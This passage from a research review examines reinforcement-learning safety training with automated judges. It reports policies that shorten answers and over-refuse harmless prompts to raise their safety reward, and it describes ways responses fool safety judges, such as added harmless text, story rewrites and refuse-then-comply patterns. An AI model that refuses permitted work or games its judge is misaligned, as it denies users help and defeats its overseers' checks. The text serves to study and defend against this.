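A policy can also raise its safety reward by becoming less useful. When Llama trained on Jev's probability, the average length of its answers to general instructions fell from 444 tokens to 183 and 283 in the two seeds. At step 300, gpt-oss-120b preferred these answers to the untrained policy's in only 23% and 34% of comparisons. The reward on general prompts penalised refusals but gave no credit for a good answer.

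Adding a helpfulness score on those prompts fixed most of this. Llama's win rate against the untrained policy rose to 59% and 53%, though its answers were still shorter than the originals. Qwen's rose only to 44% and 47%. Safety generally didn't suffer, since HarmBench attack success was no higher than with the plain probability in three of the four runs.

Over-refusal was harder to fix. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless prompts that look harmful, and the untrained Qwen policy refused 18% of them. After training on Jev's probability, it refused 48% in one seed and 77% in the other. With the helpfulness score, it refused 70% and 27%. Llama's refusal rate instead fell with the plain probability, from 29% to 26% in one seed and 16% in the other.

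GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation could be partly responsible for Qwen's behaviour. If seven refusals each have a 1% probability of harm and a careful, useful answer to the same request has 3%, the useful answer gets an advantage of −2.65. The policy then learns that refusing is always best, and this may spread to borderline prompts. Only 40% of Qwen's harmful-prompt groups lacked a signal, compared with 70–75% for Llama, so Qwen had more opportunities to learn from small differences in the judge's scores. Some of those differences probably reflected real differences in harm, and others were noise.

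The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a more extreme case. The developers trained Qwen3-4B with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The first reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The developers first sampled eight responses per prompt and discarded every prompt on which all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe. This avoids many groups that would provide no training signal, but it also removes the prompts on which the policy always complies.

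The results below are for the mode in which the model answers without writing out its reasoning. Two models other than the training judge judged safety, so the policy could not score well just by fooling that judge.

| Reward | Safe according to WildGuard | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained policy) | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Safety only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
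| Safety, helpfulness and refusal penalty | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so a policy that refused every harmful prompt and no harmless ones would have a refusal rate of 90.5%. If the reported rate covers the whole set, the policy trained only for safety must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts.

The second reward starts from a helpfulness score and caps it at −5 for a refusal and −10 for an unsafe response. The refusal cap applies to harmful prompts too, which pushes the policy to find a safe answer instead of declining. The reward also scores safe responses by how helpful they are, so a group of eight safe responses can still provide a training signal. The two judges agree on the safety of the policy that refuses nearly everything, but they differ by almost 12 points on the policy trained with this second reward.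 Safety is easier to judge when the response is a plain refusal, so a reward that discourages refusals depends more on the judge's accuracy.

Other developers use similar designs. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a graded harmfulness score from a content-moderation service on harmful prompts and a general reward model on harmless ones. This gave a better trade-off between safety and refusals than using the general reward model for all prompts. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), GPT-4o rewards refusals on harmful prompts and penalises them on harmless ones, and a format check sets the total reward to zero if the response is garbled. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead rewards the policy for exploring risky interpretations of a request in its reasoning, provided it ends with a safe answer. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had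 the best trade-off between safety and refusals among the open models of its size and class in the comparison.

### Reasoning models that comply every time

Groups can also lack a signal because the policy never refuses. Chen and colleagues trained open reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. In preliminary runs with a 1-or-0 safety reward, half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe. The policies probably complied with some prompts almost every time and responded safely to others much more often. If the chance of a safe response were the same on every prompt, it would have to be about 8% to produce this many unsafe groups.

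A policy can still change when all eight rewards are equal, because the training objective may contain other terms. Chen and colleagues used a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. They prove that these two terms make the policy's probabilities more even among unsafe responses with equal scores. Their experiments gave the two terms equal weight, so each response's probability moves towards the square root of its probability under the reference model, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Two unsafe responses with probabilities of 90% and 10% under the reference model would move towards 75% and 25%.

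The policy then produces more varied harmful responses, but no fewer of them. Chen and colleagues observed this pattern during training on difficult prompts. It depends on the entropy bonus, without which the KL penalty would pull the policy back towards the reference model.

Their remedy, called Beacon, adds supervised training on a safe example response for each harmful prompt, so the policy has something safe to learn from even when all eight sampled responses are harmful. Beacon also uses graded scores from the reward model ArmoRM, drops the quarter of responses with the least contrast in their advantages, and adds an extra KL penalty on harmless prompts only. The table gives the average error of Qwen3-8B over three tests of harmful responses and one of needless refusals.

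| Training | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| GRPO | 15.5% |
| Three GRPO variants meant to address groups without signal | 16.1–16.5% |
| Supervised training, then GRPO | 12.5% |
| Beacon without the safe examples | 4.7% |
| Beacon | 1.9% |

The three variants did no better than ordinary GRPO. They change how the algorithm computes advantages, which doesn't teach the policy what a safe response looks like. The safe examples do teach this, but Beacon did much better than GRPO even without them. Its graded scores may explain some of that difference, because they can rank responses even when the whole group is unsafe. Chen and colleagues didn't directly compare graded and 1-or-0 rewards, so their results only indirectly support the finding by Lee and colleagues.

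A safety reward adds less when the policy starts out safer. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports GRPO runs on Qwen3-4B with a balanced mix of safety and general prompts, and with general prompts and no safety reward. Without the safety prompts and rewards, the ordinary base model finished 13.2 points less safe, while a version that had learned about safety in an earlier training stage finished 1.4 points less safe. This would be expected if a safer policy produces fewer groups with a training signal, though the earlier training may also have made the model's safe behaviour more durable.

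### Evidence about judge errors in safety training

Few of these experiments show how the training judge's errors affected the policy. Chen and colleagues had people and GPT-6 check the final Qwen3-8B policies, and both agreed closely with the automatic evaluation, but this doesn't test the ArmoRM scores used in training. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models on safety rewards, compares the grades from its training judge, GPT-4o, with human labels. *SafeGRPO* (2025) trains models that handle images and text, using rule-based rewards for both the safety tags the model assigns and its behaviour. Removing either part of the reward made the model less safe on every benchmark.

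Researchers have measured how well training tolerates random reward errors in mathematics and code. We found no study that deliberately flips safety labels during GRPO, so this tolerance remains untested for policies that start out mostly safe.

The closest evidence comes from the runs in which Lee and colleagues sent Jev's uncertain cases to GPT-4o mini. In the human audit, GPT-4o mini flagged seven of the nine harmful responses among such cases but also 58% of the harmless ones, for a J of about 0.2. Training Llama with GPT-4o mini's verdicts on uncertain cases raised its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard to 50% and 39%, compared with 26% and 16% for Jev's probability alone, without a clear gain in safety. These runs can't replace an experiment with random flips, because GPT-4o mini's false alarms were probably systematic and the audited responses came from other runs. They do suggest that false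 alarms on a small, uncertain share of responses can make a policy refuse far more often.

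## Choosing and benchmarking a safety judge

The benchmark scores of Jev and WildGuard gave no indication that training with them would produce different results. On WildGuardTest, a standard benchmark of human-labelled responses, Lee and colleagues measured F1 scores of 0.768 for Jev and 0.763 for WildGuard. With probabilities as the reward, the two judges also left similar shares of harmful-prompt groups without signal. But the harm that the training judge confidently passed, as measured by a second reference judge, fell in 10 of 11 runs with Jev and rose in both runs with WildGuard.

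### What the benchmarks measure

Most safety-judge benchmarks give the judge a fixed set of responses, compare its verdicts with human labels and report an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{harmful responses flagged}}{\text{all responses flagged} + \text{all harmful responses}}$$

*GLiGuard* (2026) introduces a new judge and follows the usual practice of macro-averaging, which weights each F1 score equally. The table lists several common test sets, with sizes from *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026).

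| Test set | Responses | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,689 | 16.7% |
| XSTest-Response | 446 | 17.5% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 50.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 813 | 48.5% |
| SafeRLHF | 5,978 | 55.2% |
| PolyGuardPrompts (17 languages) | 29,053 | 16.6% |

F1 depends on both the judge and the share of responses that are harmful. A judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and flags 5% of safe ones has an F1 of 0.92 when half the responses are harmful, 0.84 when 17% are, and 0.41 when 2% are. Its J is 0.85 in all three cases. Small test sets also give wide margins of error. XSTest-Response, which collects responses to prompts that test for needless refusals, has about 78 harmful responses. If a judge misses 10% of them, the 95% interval for its true miss rate is 5% to 19%.

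The safety parts of RewardBench and RewardBench 2 test ranking instead. A reward model gets credit for scoring the preferred response to a prompt, such as a refusal of a dangerous request, above the alternatives. This is closer to GRPO, which also compares responses to the same prompt, but the size of the gap between the responses' scores doesn't affect the benchmark result.

Newer test sets mostly widen coverage. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) adds a benchmark of Chinese safety questions and cites GuardBench, which combines 40 existing datasets. A larger collection still can't show how a judge will score eight responses from a particular policy, or whether the judge's mistakes share a feature that the policy can learn to produce.

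### Changes in style and source

A judge's error rates can change when only the style of a response changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful. They used a language model to rewrite the responses in other styles, and new human labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time. In a separate test, they added harmless text before and after each response. The last three columns give the share of harmful responses that each judge labeled safe.

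| Judge | Accuracy, original | Original | Rewritten as a story | Harmless text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93% | 2% | 12% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83% | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 70% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original responses, but it called every response safe once they contained the extra text. With the story style, it missed more harmful responses but flagged fewer safe ones, so its accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%. The share of harmful responses it missed rose from 2% to 12%, but there were only 50 harmful responses, so this is a change from one miss to six, and the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

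The HarmBench classifier withstood the text added on both sides, but a long enough harmless ending raised its miss rate to 94%. A policy could learn to pad its answers in this way if padding raised its reward. Lee and colleagues ran a milder test on Jev, appending sentences such as a claim that the response was safe. These sentences changed at most 1.7% of Jev's verdicts on harmful responses, but this is weak evidence of how Jev would handle longer additions.

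*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for responses to jailbreak attacks. It compared four judges with 6,642 human labels. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, three of the judges were between 51% and 59% accurate. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the responses. When the attacker sent the harmful request unchanged, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

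These figures understate the judges' overall accuracy because of how the responses were sampled. To reduce labeling, the study included only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The judges therefore had to distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones that a similar judge had misclassified. The sample excludes harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, which matter most if the judge is used as a reward.

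A judge's definition of harm can also differ from the developer's. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges altered safety rules and counted how many verdicts changed. The judges mostly kept applying their own definitions of safety. Explaining unfamiliar terms helped more, raising F1 by an average of 0.06 on 194 prompts that used recent slang or referred to recent events. Most of the tests used prompts rather than responses, though Alloula and colleagues report consistent results for both. A developer with unusual rules, such as those for a journalism tool that has to describe violence, can't assume that a judge will follow them just because they are in its instructions.

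### Measuring errors on the policy's own responses

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies that train on imperfect verifiers. Researchers would report both error rates, or J and its margin of error, for responses the policy generated early and late in training. To calculate these figures, people label a sample of the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts.

The false-positive rate takes many labels to estimate when harm is rare. If 2% of responses are harmful, finding 50 harmful ones requires labeling about 2,500 randomly sampled responses. If the judge passed ten of the 50 harmful responses, the estimated rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 33%.

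Stratified sampling needs fewer labels. The developer sorts the responses into categories and labels a larger share of the responses in categories where harm is likely. Suppose a policy writes 100,000 responses, of which 2,000 are harmful. The judge catches 1,600 of the harmful responses, and a second judge flags 280 of the 400 that the first one misses.

| Category | Responses | Harmful | Labels | Harmful responses found |
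|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 4,500 | 1,600 | 150 | 53 |
| Judge passes, second judge flags | 2,200 | 280 | 300 | 38 |
| Both pass, not a plain refusal | 5,300 | 120 | 300 | 7 |
| Both pass, plain refusal | 88,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

About 98 of these 750 labeled responses are harmful, compared with 15 of 750 chosen at random. The developer then has to weight each category by its size, which corrects the estimated share of harmful responses that the judge misses from 46% to 20%. By our calculation, the weighted estimate has a margin of error of about six points, roughly half the margin from 2,500 random labels.

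The saving depends on plain refusals never being harmful. If one in 1,000 were harmful, the true false-positive rate would be 23%, and a check of 300 refusals would turn up no harmful ones about three times out of four. Lee and colleagues sampled responses for their human audit in a similar way. They estimate that only 0.1% of the responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard labeled safe were harmful, but the estimate is based on 98 human labels, only 15 of them for refusals.

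A developer comparing the start and end of training needs both the false-positive rate and the amount of passed harm, because the first can rise while the second falls, as happened in most of the runs with Jev's probability.

Neither error rate shows whether the policy can exploit the errors. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, training collapsed with a checker whose J started at about 0.85 or higher.

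### Measuring the signal and its quality

A developer can measure the share of groups with a signal without human labels. The developer samples the planned number of responses to each of a few hundred training prompts, scores them using the same form of reward as in training, and counts the groups whose rewards are not all equal. The result applies only to that policy and that form of reward. It does not measure the judge's quality, since assigning rewards by coin flip would also give almost every group a signal.

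To check whether the score differences track harm, the developer has people label every response in some groups. The judge's accuracy is the share of pairs of a safe and a harmful response from the same group in which the safe one scored higher, with ties counted as half. A judge that guesses gets 50%. When 2% of responses are harmful, only 15% of groups of eight contain a harmful one, so these pairs are scarce. The developer can look for them in groups where two judges disagree.

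The labels should also cover some groups in which every response is equally safe. Standard GRPO enlarges any score differences in these groups, so the policy may learn to prefer a particular length or tone. The raw scores are worth checking as well as the verdicts, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no consistent relationship between individual judges' scores and human ratings on a five-point scale for responses from Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging several judges' scores didn't produce a clear relationship either.

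### Errors by topic and format

Errors that a policy can exploit may be too rare to noticeably change the judge's overall error rate, so developers should also measure error rates by topic, language, length and format. Formats to separate include stories, answers with long disclaimers, and responses that refuse and then comply.

Dividing the labels by topic soon leaves few for each one. Health prompts made up about 10% of the harmful training prompts used by Lee and colleagues, and their audit included 34 health responses, too few to estimate how much harmful health content Jev confidently passed. Searching through many topics after training will also turn up some patterns by chance.

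Rewriting responses that already have labels, as Eiras and colleagues did, is an easier way to test one feature at a time. Gupta and Joshi also recommend attacking the judge, and cite language-model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. A judge that passes such tests can still be exploited during reinforcement learning, as happened with a reward model they describe that had resisted gradient-based attacks.

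### Four stages of validation

Lee and colleagues combine several of these measurements in a four-stage protocol. Before training, the developer settles the wording of the judge's question and chooses the lowest confidence threshold at which the judge's confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled responses. For Jev, that threshold was 93%.

The next stage is to test the judge on fixed, human-labelled responses to find out whether its confident errors are mainly missed harm or false alarms, whether its probabilities match observed frequencies, and whether other judges make the same mistakes. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 1.4 percentage points for Jev and 5.6 for WildGuard. But standard GRPO depends mainly on the order of scores within a group, so good calibration may matter less for training than for setting a threshold.

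The third stage is a training run. Early and late in the run, a reference judge that plays no part in the reward measures how much harm the training judge confidently approves. The training judge passes this stage if the 95% interval for the change lies entirely below zero, and fails if it lies entirely above. The interval comes from resampling whole prompts, because responses to the same prompt are not independent. This stage doesn't measure needless refusals, which need a separate check.

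If the interval includes zero, or a second reference judge shows a significant increase, the decision goes to a human audit. The second reference judge is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the training judge, which is hard to arrange. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the three judges that had been right 51–59% of the time were right on only 17–30% of the responses that all the other judges got wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

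Human labels are the only check in the protocol that doesn't rely on another model, but people disagree about borderline responses. Lee and colleagues also audited only the last 50 steps, which can show how often the judge was still confidently passing harmful responses, but not whether this had become more common during training. Labelling responses from the start of training as well would show whether it had. They set only the threshold rule in advance and drew the other criteria from the same experiments, so the protocol needs testing on other judges.

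Gupta and Joshi's protocol covers the rest of the experiment. They ask researchers to report the judge's exact version, how often the judge returns an invalid answer, and results for both the best and the final checkpoint. They also ask for several random seeds, more than one model family, and comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone.

### When the judge changes

Vendors update commercial judges, so a judge that passed every check may later behave differently. When Jev moved from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their offline test items for $0.14. The two versions gave the same verdict on 98.2–99.3% of items, depending on the dataset. The new version confidently passed 29 harmful WildGuardTest responses, and the old one passed 30.

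They kept the 93% threshold because it still met the accuracy rule. Choosing a new threshold would have lowered it to 86% because of one or two labelled items. Their protocol also repeats the training stage after an update, and all four stages if a different judge replaces the old one. They used the old version of Jev to train Llama and the new version to train Qwen, so no experiment isolates the update's effect on training.

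Agreement on verdicts isn't enough when the reward is a probability, because the scores can change while the verdicts stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes three ways a new version's scores can differ from the old version's. The judges in that study rated machine-learning research proposals, but each kind of change has a clear consequence for GRPO.

| Change | Example | Likely effect on GRPO |
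|---|---|---|
| All scores shift | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than 3.5 | Cancels within a group, unless a threshold turns the scores into yes or no |
| The order changes | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Different responses get reinforced |
| Scores bunch together | Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | More groups without signal |

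A change in how a judge orders proposals can be an improvement, as when Gemma 4 separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better than Gemma 3 did. The bunching in Mistral's scores is harder to notice, because the model still wrote a specific justification for each proposal. Rewording the prompt partly restored the differences between its scores. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) cites a similar finding, that replacing words in a grading rubric with synonyms can change the results. A developer should therefore treat a new prompt as a new version of the judge.

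Zhang and Yang propose auditing a judge with about 200 calls on items of known quality. They advise against using a new version of the judge if more than half its scores have the same value or if it barely separates good items from bad. They also recommend rescoring if the old and new versions agree with each other on the ranking less than each agrees with itself when repeated. A perfect safety judge would give most responses from a safe policy the same score, so the audit needs a balanced mix of safe and harmful responses. For a judge used in training, the best test items would be saved groups of responses from the policy.

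### Choosing between two judges

Suppose a developer is choosing between two judges that give yes/no rewards. The developer labels 1,000 of the policy's responses to harmful prompts and finds 100 harmful. The last two rows assume random errors and the same rate of harm on every prompt. The final row also assumes large groups.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a benchmark | 94% | 88% |
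| Accuracy on the policy's responses | 91% | 89% |
| Harmful responses passed | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Safe responses flagged | 0 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| J | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Groups of eight with a signal | 8% | 77% |
| Standard GRPO's gradient, compared with a perfect judge | 30% | 56% |

Judge A is more accurate on both sets of responses but labels almost everything safe. If the errors are random, Judge B is the better choice, and its advantage is even larger under Dr. GRPO, where the gradient is proportional to J.

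Judge A might do better if the developer used its probabilities instead of its verdicts, which could be nearly uniform even if the judge ranked the responses correctly. The developer can test this by comparing the judge's probabilities for safe and harmful responses within the same group.

The case for Judge B depends on what its errors have in common. If the 20 harmful responses that it passes all begin with a refusal and then comply, the policy can learn to write more responses like these. Judge B gives a signal in about ten times as many groups, so the policy might learn this exploit faster than with Judge A. If the 90 safe responses that it flags are mostly careful, useful answers, training will push the policy towards refusal. Sorting the errors by topic and format would reveal either problem.

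If the errors show no pattern, the best remaining test is to do a short training run with each judge and check the results against a second judge and human labels. A short run can still miss an exploit that takes hundreds of steps to appear.

### Precision or J

Researchers disagree about which single measure developers should use to choose a judge. Gupta and Joshi note that Plesner and colleagues advise prioritising precision (the share of accepted responses that are actually good), while Rad and colleagues advise maximising J.

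The argument for precision is that false positives directly reward bad behaviour and can cause a collapse if the policy learns to produce them, while false negatives mostly remove some of the signal. The argument for J is that both kinds of error weaken the signal, and that a judge can achieve high precision by rejecting most good responses.

A third judge might pass only 5 of the 100 harmful responses above but flag 450 of the 900 safe ones. Its precision would be slightly higher than Judge B's (99% vs. 98%), but its J would be lower (0.45 vs. 0.70). If the errors are random, the standard GRPO gradient with large groups is about twice as large under Judge B as under the third judge. The third judge could still be better if the policy can exploit the harmful responses that Judge B misses.

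Precision is a poor guide for safety training because most responses are already safe. If 2% of a policy's responses are harmful, a judge that labels every response safe has 98% precision. Precision is more informative when a policy fails most programming tasks, which is closer to the setting where Plesner and colleagues compared their judges.

J avoids this problem but does not distinguish exploitable errors from random ones. For safety, a reasonable approach is to reject judges with low J on the policy's own responses, then choose among the rest by examining the harmful responses they pass. We found no study comparing the two selection rules in safety training.

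### Judges for evaluation and filtering

Accuracy matters as much as usual when a judge only measures a finished model. The evaluator needs a correct count of harmful responses, and it doesn't matter if all the responses to one prompt get the same score. The judge's error rates still have to be similar across the models or attacks being compared. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and appeared to be the most successful of those compared. It ranked as the least successful after the results were corrected for harmless responses that the judge had flagged as harmful.

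The judge that supplied the reward is a bad choice for evaluating the policy's safety, because training may have taught the policy to produce harm that the judge misses.

A deployment filter blocks or allows each response, so its threshold matters. If a judge adds 0.2 to every probability of harm, GRPO subtracts the error along with the group mean, but a filter would start blocking safe answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* uses one decision rule for all its test sets because the type of the next request is unknown in deployment. In its tests, choosing a separate threshold for each set raised the average F1 by about three points, but this gain wouldn't be available in deployment. Its filter also checks responses as the model writes them, so it may have to decide before the harmful part appears.
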